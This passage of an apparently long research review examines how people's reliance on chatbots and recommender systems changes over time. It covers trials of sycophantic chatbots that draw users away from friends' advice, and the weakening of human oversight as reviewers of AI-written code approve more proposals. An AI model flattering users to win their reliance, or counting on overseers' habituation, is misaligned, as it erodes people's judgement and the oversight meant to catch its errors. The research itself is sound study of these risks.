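Only the sycophancy trial had a group without a chatbot, and that group answered surveys only at the start and end, so most of the results can't isolate the effect of using a chatbot versus not using one.

### Closeness, liking and attachment

In *Tailored to you*, people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day. Their sense of closeness to it rose by 0.15 points (0.19 standard deviations) per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. They also rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate each day (by 0.12 standard deviations per session), and their messages contained more personal information.

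Reported closeness to the chatbot grew in every group. Personalisation did not increase it, although the amount people disclosed rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the growth in closeness may instead reflect growing familiarity with the survey. The topic also changed every day, and people may have disclosed more because of the later topics.

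The sycophancy trial found something similar over three weeks. Its sycophantic chatbot agreed with users and supported their views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. People felt slightly better understood by both chatbots as the sessions went on, even though neither remembered earlier sessions. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth lost some of its appeal over repeated conversations. They varied the behaviour of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding different doses of a steering vector, a trained pattern, to its internal activity. At a dose of +1, the model joked, claimed to have had experiences and showed great interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale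 than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end of the study more than a steadily deepening bond.

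Judging by their ratings, 23% of people became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. About a quarter would have done so if both ratings had drifted up or down at random, so the differences between conditions are more informative. For every 23 people, one more showed this pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was one more for every 11.

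The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and were weaker at +1, perhaps because people found so much warmth from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as a dose of +0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

Repeated use mattered too. After four weeks, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship than people with a relationship-avoiding one. In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to how they answered the same questions a month later.

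The trials' results conflict on one point. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people came to feel less connected and less well understood, by 1.7 points a week, while in the sycophancy trial they came to feel better understood. The trials used different questions, models and topics. Half of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial spent the month debating UK policy, which gave the chatbot little information about them, but the decline also occurred in the emotional conversations.

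### Turning to AI instead of people

Closeness to a chatbot matters more if people start consulting it in place of friends who might disagree with them. Participants in the sycophancy trial reported every week how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with the sycophantic chatbot than for those with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

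The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of the difference, finding it helpful for 48%, and feeling better after talking to it for 34%. The three overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Greater certainty did not account for the difference, since people with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. People who return to a chatbot because they feel understood may have less reason to stop when its advice turns out badly than people who return because it makes them surer of themselves.

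People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

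Since the group without a chatbot did not answer the weekly questions, the trial can't show whether ordinary use shifted people's preferences. Shi and colleagues come closer to testing this, because some of their participants talked to ChatGPT every day about impersonal topics. Before and after the 28 days, participants were asked separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, so they could say yes to both.

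| Daily topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Freely chosen | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

After a month of daily use, only people who talked about personal matters or chose their own topics became more willing to confide in AI. But it didn't take much personal conversation. The shift was almost as large in the group that chose its own topics as in the personal group, although only about 10% of conversations in the first group were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43% in the other.

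Drop-out is the main weakness of this trial. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the researchers analysed 981, or 39%. The groups differed at the start: 31.6% of those with personal topics would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of those with non-personal ones. With roughly 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. People who disliked confiding in a machine may have quit when asked to do it every day. After adjusting for people's initial preferences, the researchers still found that the odds of choosing AI afterwards were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one, but they couldn't adjust for how the people who left would have changed.

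Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to the stranger. The researchers call such choices path-dependent, because the partner people talk to first affects which one they choose later.

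The paper's counts suggest that talking to a stranger changed people's preferences more than talking to the AI did. Among people randomly paired with the AI, 68% already preferred AI before the conversation, so that share barely rose. Among those paired with a stranger, it fell from 62% to 46%, partly because people found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected. People who get used to confiding in a chatbot may therefore have fewer chances to discover that others are kinder than they fear.

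### Whether closer users follow more advice

People can feel close to a chatbot and want to talk to it without doing what it suggests, and the trials provide much weaker evidence that they followed more of its advice over time. In *Tailored to you*, people's reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose in every group, but only by 0.08 points per session, about half as fast as closeness. People with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice on the first day, perhaps because the advice felt presumptuous from a chatbot they had just started using. Those whose chatbot knew their survey answers then partly caught up.

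The trial also tested over-reliance directly. After the last session, the AI suggested uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and people decided which to accept. Personalisation made no significant difference to how many impossible uses they accepted. People took this test only once, so the trial can't show whether they would have accepted fewer on the first day.

In the sycophancy trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported a stronger intention to act on its advice than people with the other chatbots did, but this intention did not grow over the three weeks. Of the ratings taken after every session, only feeling understood grew.

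Kirk and colleagues measured reliance more broadly, asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Reliance was higher among those who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Over the same month, people's ratings of how helpful the conversations were fell for emotional topics relative to political ones. This is surprising if people rely on a chatbot because it helps them, but the gap could also have widened because reliance fell among those discussing politics, who may have had few problems to bring back to a chatbot they had used to discuss topics such as tax.

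### One year after a month of emotional use

The longest follow-up of a randomised trial, reported in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), is small. In the original five-week experiment, in the summer of 2024, 89 people used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day to talk about topics such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 carried on as usual. During the experiment, the first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. In August 2025, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey.

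By then, five weeks of daily emotional conversations had no statistically significant effect on people's dependence on AI, their attitudes to it or their problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of their lives. With only 69 and 45 people in the two groups, though, the study would probably have missed any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the effects in the trials above were smaller than that.

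Problematic use was low, averaging 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The best predictor was people's motivation for using AI a year earlier. Those whose motivation was one standard deviation stronger scored 0.37 points higher, whether they had wanted company, escape, entertainment or practical help. Of the personal characteristics that Suh and colleagues examined, including loneliness and impulsivity, only age predicted problematic use, with older people reporting more problems.

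What people used AI for explained more of this link than how often they used it. People with strong motives of any kind were more likely to be using AI to manage their feelings a year later, and those who did so reported more problematic use. Suh and colleagues suggest that companies could watch for a drift towards emotional use as an early warning. But people reported their emotional use and their problematic use in the same survey, so either could have led to the other. The two measures may also overlap, because the researchers based their measure of problematic use on a scale that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

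The people most at risk may have been missing from the follow-up. Those who did not return were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

### A panel in which willingness reportedly fell

Participants in all of these trials were told to keep talking to a chatbot. Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen instead surveyed Americans about AI in their ordinary lives, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. According to Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*, people rated how useful, creepy and trustworthy they found their favourite AI, and how willing they were to let AI make decisions or do particular tasks for them. The abstract describes the planned tests but gives no results.

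WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarizes the results of a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months. The description matches the Tübingen panel, although the summary does not name the institute. People became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was greatest in personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. People who trusted AI more, or saw it as more human, were more willing to delegate and disclose. The summary gives no figures for these results, so the size of the decline is unclear.

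The panel shrank from 1,007 people in the first wave to 768, 658, 611, 564 and then 514, according to *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft guide to the data. Ehrhardt gives 434 for the last wave, perhaps after further exclusions. About 76% of respondents were AI users in every wave, so the panel did not shrink simply because users left and sceptics stayed. The average age rose only from 38.7 to 40.4.

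Similar demographics don't show that the people who left had similar opinions to those who stayed. Suppose that willingness to delegate fell by an average of 10 points among the 434 who stayed. It would have to have risen by an average of 7.6 points among the 573 who left for the original sample to show no overall change. That seems unlikely, since people growing keener on AI have little reason to abandon a survey about it. If people left because they were losing interest in AI, the true decline would be larger than reported. But if the fall among those who stayed was smaller, a smaller rise among those who left would offset it.

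The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's data page, *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, lists data files for all six waves. Researchers could use them to check whether people who dropped out had been less willing to delegate in their last survey than people who stayed, and whether the decline still appears when each person's answers are compared only with their own earlier answers.

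#### Why the panel and the trials might differ

The results of the panel and the month-long OpenAI trial seem to conflict on whether people become more willing to confide in AI as they use it. One reason may be that the trial had many people discuss their personal lives with ChatGPT every day, while someone in the panel might have used it only for work emails. People in the trial who kept to non-personal topics did not become more willing to confide in AI either. The difference in topics could explain why willingness didn't rise in the panel, but not why it fell.

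People may also have overestimated at the start of the panel what they would hand over. Someone who has never asked a chatbot to write a condolence letter may like the idea until she reads the result. The WRKdefined summary describes the decline as people calibrating their reliance. That may be right for some tasks, but falling willingness alone doesn't show it. AI improved throughout those ten months, so people who became warier might have moved further from the right level of reliance.

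### Asking chatbots what to think and do

Usage records show what people delegate in practice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people consult large language models on subjective personal questions. It distinguishes asking for a verdict, which the researchers call "oracle" use, from asking for help in reaching one. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants the model to judge, while one who asks what might make such criticism fair still has to judge for herself. Asking for a plan or a finished message is also oracle use, but asking for some options or for edits to one's own draft is not.

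The researchers used a language model to classify about 68,000 public prompts and 140,834 messages that 52 people donated from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human experts. In the larger public collection, which runs from February 2023 to May 2024, people's personal questions were increasingly requests to interpret a situation or judge someone's behaviour, and less often requests for options.

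The donated histories run from December 2022 to August 2026 and show a stronger trend. The share of oracle requests rose over successive three-month periods (a correlation of 0.80), mostly because people increasingly asked the AI to make decisions and interpret situations for them. The correlation shows that the rise was steady but doesn't measure its size. The donors were also an unusual group, since only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey used AI regularly enough for personal matters to qualify, and 52 of those shared their data. The sample therefore excluded people who had given up on AI advice.

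This is the opposite of what the Tübingen panel reportedly found, but the panel measured how willing a broad group of Americans said they were to delegate, whereas the donated messages show what a few committed users asked for. Asking for a verdict also doesn't mean following it, since someone may ask a chatbot whether to quit her job to find out which answer she was hoping for.

#### What makes people ask for verdicts

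Cheng and colleagues tested whether people ask an AI for verdicts more readily than they ask another person. They had 520 people discuss a decision with a chatbot, but told some of them it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI asked for verdicts in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% among those who thought it was a person. The chatbot also played a human role with the second group, so its different style may explain part of the gap.

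The chatbot's behaviour also seems to matter. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis of 95,405 messages from the sycophancy trial, users asked for a verdict in 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% of those to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. People may ask for verdicts more often when a chatbot takes a position, even an unwelcome one.

Requests for verdicts increased significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot but not with the neutral one. With only 12 sessions, however, the two trends (correlations of 0.62 and 0.40) are too similar to tell apart, so they don't establish that flattery makes people hand over more and more of their judgement. There is better evidence that the chatbots differed in the overall level of requests than in how much requests grew.

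### Caution alongside growing use

Chatbot use has grown in the United States even though many adults in Pew's 2026 survey thought that AI would make society worse. *Tailored to you* cites surveys from 2026 in which about a quarter of US adults, and more than half of UK adults, said they used AI every day. These findings don't show that trust falls as use rises, because people can think that AI will do harm overall and still find their own chatbots useful.

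Even people who become more cautious can end up depending on AI for more decisions. Suppose a user consults a chatbot about 20 decisions a month and delegates 10 of them to it. Two years later, she consults it about 80 a month and delegates 24. She now delegates 30% of the decisions she discusses with it, down from 50%, and might truthfully tell a survey that she has become more careful, but she delegates more than twice as many decisions as before.

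Asking a chatbot takes only a few seconds, so someone might do it even if she expects a poor answer, and the answer may still influence her. If she came to trust the chatbot less, she would use it less only if asking no longer seemed worth those few seconds.

People may also misjudge their own habits. Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 donors to rank the ways they used AI before showing them an analysis of their messages. Only 12 correctly named their most common use. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make decisions fourth, but it came first in their messages. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives second, but it came second to last. If people are this inaccurate in general, a survey could record growing caution among users who are delegating more to AI, and neither they nor the researchers would notice. Records of behaviour, such as those showing that coding-agent users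 came to approve fewer actions one by one, avoid this problem.

After seeing the analysis, 23 of the donors said they used AI more than they wanted to, 25 thought their use was about right, and four wanted to use it more. People who want to cut back might not do so partly because they like direct answers. Cheng and colleagues asked 200 other people to compare ordinary chatbot answers with ones designed to leave more of the thinking to the user. They preferred the ordinary answers overall, but thought the others would do more to help them develop their own interpretation. The researchers also note that users can give higher ratings to "disempowering" exchanges, such as those where a chatbot writes out a sensitive personal message word for word. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings may therefore make it better at replacing their judgement, even if many of them would rather judge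 for themselves.

People can also trust an AI adviser more than a human one without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI or a human adviser, or received no advice. They rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human (d = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

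Seeing their own records might help people notice how much they rely on AI. When Cheng and colleagues asked the donors what they would change, 19 of the 52 said they planned to rely less on AI for verdicts. One donor felt "a little gross" on learning how often they asked the AI what to do. The researchers recorded these plans right after people saw the analysis, so they would need a second donation of messages months later to tell whether anyone kept to them.

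## What years with recommender systems do to users' choices

People have taken advice from recommender systems for much longer than from chatbots. These systems choose and order films, products or posts for each user, and search engines do something similar with web pages. A ranked list can influence people even if it doesn't feel like advice, because it puts some options in front of them and others where few will look.

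### How choices and rankings affect each other

A typical recommender system ranks items by its estimate of how likely the user is to click on, watch or respond to them. She picks from the few near the top. The system adds her choice to its data and uses the data to produce the next ranking, which limits what she can pick next. As this loop repeats, her taste may change, and so may the system's estimate of it, but either can change without the other.

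Suppose a user likes cooking and travel videos equally, but six of her first ten clicks happen to be on cooking. The system then fills 60% of her screen with cooking videos. She still has no preference and picks at random, so about 60% of her next clicks are on cooking too, which makes the system's mistaken estimate of her preferences look correct. After a few months, she may really have come to prefer cooking, but her clicks would look the same if she had preferred it all along.

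In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2017), Joachims, Granka and colleagues compared people's clicks on search results with their eye movements and separate relevance ratings. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, and are more safely read as comparisons between the options people saw. If the user in the example sees 60 cooking videos and 40 travel videos, and clicks on six cooking videos and four travel videos, she has clicked on one in ten of each kind, which correctly suggests that she likes them equally.

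Such comparisons still don't show whether a user is satisfied. Someone who opens an app every evening may do so out of enjoyment or habit, and her clicks can stay steady either way.

In a long experiment at Facebook, ads reduced the time people spent on the site but did not measurably change how much they valued it. Since 2013, the company has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53,166 people with and without ads. Those with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week. The researchers also offered people money to give up Facebook for a month. The median price was $31.04 for those with ads and $31.95 for those without, which was not a significant difference. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

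Such prices can't fully separate satisfaction from habit either, because a person with a strong habit may also demand a lot to break it. People who had been on Facebook longer asked for more money. They may have grown to value it or become dependent on it, or the people who valued it least may already have left.

### Learning to trust the top of the list

In 2007, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues published *In Google we trust*, an experiment on whether people follow a search engine's ranking or their own judgement. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) reported that 22 undergraduates each searched for answers to ten questions. The researchers kept Google's original order for one group, secretly swapped the top two results for another, and secretly reversed all ten for a third.

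The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the descriptions of those links were less relevant. Those who saw worse rankings seem to have noticed that something was wrong, because they examined the results more carefully, but they were still less successful.

In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in Germany in 2016. The students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a page of reversed results, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal one. They still looked mostly at the top of the page, but a result's relevance affected whether they clicked on it more than its position did.

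Nine years of experience with search engines may have made people more discerning, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. The German study had only 25 participants, and many of them were studying library and information management, so they probably knew more about searching than most people. They also rated the results' relevance after each search, so they might have been inclined to give high ratings to whatever they had clicked on.

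People could favour high-ranked results just to save effort. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) discusses another explanation, that they treat a high rank as a sign that they can trust the source. Glick and Seabright found support for both in click data. Rank affected clicks partly by directing people's limited attention, but mainly because the search engine's reputation substituted for that of the individual websites.

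If so, a search engine's good record can make people trust websites they know nothing about. People probably learned that trust, since no one starts out knowing a search engine's reputation, but neither eye-tracking experiment included people who were new to search engines. The top result also isn't always much better than the rest. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a study in which people judged top-ranked results only slightly more relevant than results much further down.

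### Learning to ignore advertisements

People also learn to overlook the parts of a web page that usually contain advertisements, a tendency called banner blindness. Researchers at Google studied a broader version, which they call ads blindness, in which people become less willing to click on ads. They call the opposite change ads sightedness.

To measure these changes, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) had to separate what users had learned from the effect of what they were currently seeing. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* describes two ways to do this. In one, Google might show a group of users extra ads for, say, three months, then return them to the normal ads and compare them with a group that had normal ads throughout. Both groups now see the same thing, so any difference between them must come from their earlier experience.

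The other method gives results sooner. Each day, Google shows the extra ads to a new random sample of users who don't normally see them. These users see the same ads as the long-term group that day but have almost no history with them. The difference between the two groups shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

Hohnhold and colleagues used this method to track the effects of ten changes to Google's ads. Users' average willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. If half of the remaining change happens each month, 88% of the total change is complete after three months, but a one-week experiment would detect only about 15% of it.

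In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that people became more likely to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to useful pages, and less likely after seeing poor ones. Habituation alone would not explain this, because repetition should weaken people's response to good and bad ads alike. The pattern looks more like how people in the forecasting experiments responded to an adviser's record. Based on these findings, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

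These measurements are group averages, so they may hide differences between individuals. The process can also take much longer than three months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the music service Pandora gave people different numbers of audio ads for 21 months. People who heard more ads listened for fewer hours, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested.

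### Whether people's choices become narrower

Critics of recommender systems have warned of "filter bubbles", in which a system that learns a person's tastes offers her more and more of the same. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) looked for this among users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on users' ratings. They measured how similar films were using tags that describe their content.

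The researchers divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings. They left out the first 15 ratings and the three months after those, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. They then compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

Both the recommendations and the films people rated became less varied over time. But the choices of people who took recommendations narrowed less than those of people who ignored them. In the published paper, Nguyen and Hui describe the narrowing of recommendations as slight and add that people who took recommendations rated films more positively.

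This suggests that people narrow their own choices as they find out what they like. Someone who has enjoyed three Japanese horror films has good reason to try a fourth. But the researchers didn't assign people to take recommendations, so those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. The comparison also left out everyone who took recommendations only occasionally.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a model of users' decisions that reproduces the MovieLens result. In the model, recommendations widen the range of things each person consumes but make different people's choices more alike. For example, suppose one person watches only westerns and another only musicals. If recommendations lead both to watch the same five popular thrillers, each watches a wider range of films than before, but the two now have five films in common.

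*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) used MovieLens data to simulate users and found that the variety of recommendations fell substantially as they kept interacting with the system. This shows that feedback between recommendations and choices can reduce variety under certain assumptions about how people choose. Real users can also hear about a film from a friend, which may be why the narrowing was milder among real users on MovieLens.

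### What happens when researchers change the feed

The MovieLens researchers could only observe people's choices, but experiments on social media and video sites have changed what people see. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first, during the 2020 US election. A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed people less from sources that shared their politics.

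Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and varied its recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder, add or replace posts on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

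| Experiment | People | Length | Change to what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Not listed here | 3 months | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | None detected |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | 23,377 | 3 months | Less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | About 23 minutes | Slanted or balanced video recommendations | Few and small |
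| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | X's algorithm on or off | More conservative when switched on; no change when switched off |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five new rankings on three platforms | Slightly less hostility between parties |

Recommendations clearly affect what people choose. In the YouTube experiments, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, a balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Under the slanted system, the share of liberal videos among people's choices was 6 percentage points higher for liberals and 12 points lower for conservatives than under the balanced one.

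Those choices hardly affected opinions. The slanted system made no detectable difference in most comparisons, and the significant shifts were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first video, which the researchers chose, did influence moderates. Liu and colleagues caution that their results can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing.

Reactions to single posts may not add up to lasting change. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users felt more negative about their political opponents after reading posts the platform's algorithm selected than after reading posts from a chronological feed. But in the three-month experiment by Guess and colleagues, removing the algorithm did not significantly change how people felt about the other party in general.

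Stray and colleagues did find that, on average, their new rankings reduced a measure of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People also spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit, and reported somewhat worse experiences overall. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed them the usual feeds.

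The researchers suspect that they measured the full effect, because users tend to adjust to changes in a feed over about three months. The Pandora result is a reason to doubt that every kind of behaviour adjusts that quickly. The researchers also describe the effects as sustainable because a platform could keep the new rankings indefinitely, but the experiment did not test whether people would stay less hostile if the old rankings came back.

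### Influence that remains when the algorithm is off

The experiment on X is the best evidence that a feed's influence can continue after people stop using it. When the experiment began in the summer of 2023, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people in both groups to one feed or the other, so some switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological feed and the rest kept the feed they had.

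Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to have driven these results. Switching did not significantly change which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

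Switching the algorithm off did not move views back by a similar amount, as it should have if a feed's influence depended only on what people were currently seeing. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. A small sample can't explain this, because the comparison included 3,759 people, about three times as many as the comparison for switching the algorithm on.

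Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. A chronological feed keeps showing people posts from the accounts they follow. In a small subsample, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. The true figure may be nearer the bottom of the confidence interval (2.6 to 15.5 points), because so few extra people followed any conservative account.

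This would also help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they removed the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram. Participants kept the friends and pages they had, including any that an algorithm had once suggested. By contrast, a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook completely, and so lost those sources too, did reduce political polarisation.

The two groups on X may also have been different kinds of people. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they might have reacted more strongly to any change. The results remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

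Many of the people who switched the algorithm on had probably used it before, since it was the default. If its earlier influence had lasted in full, another seven weeks should have had little effect. Some of that influence may have faded, or X may have started to promote different posts. Researchers could test this more directly by switching the algorithm on for a random group, then off again, while continuing to measure their views, much as Google did with ads.

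Influence of this kind can last without people becoming easier to influence. A user who follows ten new activists may judge each post as critically as before but see far more posts from one side.

### How users try to steer their feeds

People who dislike what a feed shows them can try to retrain it, but they need to understand how it works. Stray and colleagues explain that platforms choose posts largely by predicting clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Someone who believes that only "likes" count might leave angry comments under posts she hates, which makes similar posts more likely to appear. She can't easily check her belief, because she never sees the feed she would have had if she hadn't commented.

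Recommendations can respond quickly to a change in behaviour. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* describes an experiment with bots that watched partisan videos and then switched to moderate ones. The recommendations beside each video became more moderate after about 30 videos, which would take six days for someone who watches five a day. Those on the homepage changed more slowly.

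Retraining the system may be harder for a person than for a bot, because a person has to stop clicking on things that still interest them. In the same research, bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users whose histories they had copied. Much of the partisan viewing therefore came from people's own choices, which retraining the system would not change.

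Controls can also change what people see without having the effect they want. On X, news outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. But a user who turned off the algorithm to escape its influence would still see posts from the accounts it had led her to follow, unless she unfollowed them. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased posts from untrustworthy sources.

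Users may not notice that they need to do anything. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, 2026) challenges the assumption that media literacy and a sense of seeing diverse content protect people from polarisation. A feed may seem diverse while mostly showing people their own side. Someone who sees posts about football, tax and immigration could think her feed is balanced, even if every post about immigration makes the same argument.

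### From ranked lists to conversations

These results apply only partly to chatbots. A recommender system influences people mostly by selecting things that others have made, while a chatbot can make the argument itself and answer objections. The small effects of 23 minutes of slanted video recommendations are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a 23-minute conversation. In the British experiments on political persuasion, a single conversation clearly shifted people's opinions.

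Users might defer more to a chatbot's first answer than to a top-ranked search result. Students who saw reversed search results could look further down the page, and many did. A chatbot often gives a single answer, so the user has to ask for alternatives before she can compare them. But she can tell a chatbot in plain words what she wants, while a feed has to infer it from her behaviour.

Early influence could also persist with a chatbot, somewhat as it did on X. If a chatbot stores the fact that a user once agreed with its view on rent caps, its later answers may start from that view, even after an update makes the model more balanced. The feed experiments did not test this, and a chatbot's memory may be easier to clear than a long list of followed accounts.

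Google's method for measuring learned behaviour may be more useful to chatbot researchers than any of its results about ads. Researchers could randomly assign people a more accurate or a less accurate chatbot for three months, then give everyone the same one. Since everyone would then be using the same model at the same time, any difference in how closely they followed its advice would come from their earlier experience.

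## What changing reliance means for human oversight of AI

A person who oversees an AI system is also deciding whether to take its advice, but she has little chance to learn from the results. A developer supervising a coding agent may approve dozens of proposals in a morning, nearly all of them correct. If she approves a bad one, she may not find out for months, or at all.

A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how well she is checking. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful, a reviewer who rejects only those ten approves 99% of proposals, while one who has stopped reading and approves everything approves 100%.

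Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that people who use an AI agent have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of its steps is safe. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of such systems weakens the attention and skills that oversight requires.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, AI agents propose changes that people can approve, send back for changes or only comment on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such proposals during about seven months of 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of their 11,429 reviews to 36.8% in the later part. They approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the share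 they sent back halved from 11.2% to 5.6%.

| Agent | Reviewers | Early approval rate | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 (5.8 to 12.3) |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 (−0.8 to 8.3) |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 (−6.4 to 9.6) |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 (−14.8 to 10.3) |

Only the rise for Copilot is clearly more than chance. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Many of these changes are probably noise, because the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, and one extra approval could raise her approval rate for half of those reviews by about 12 points. But if there were no trend, about as many reviewers should have become less approving as more approving.

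#### Habituation or justified trust

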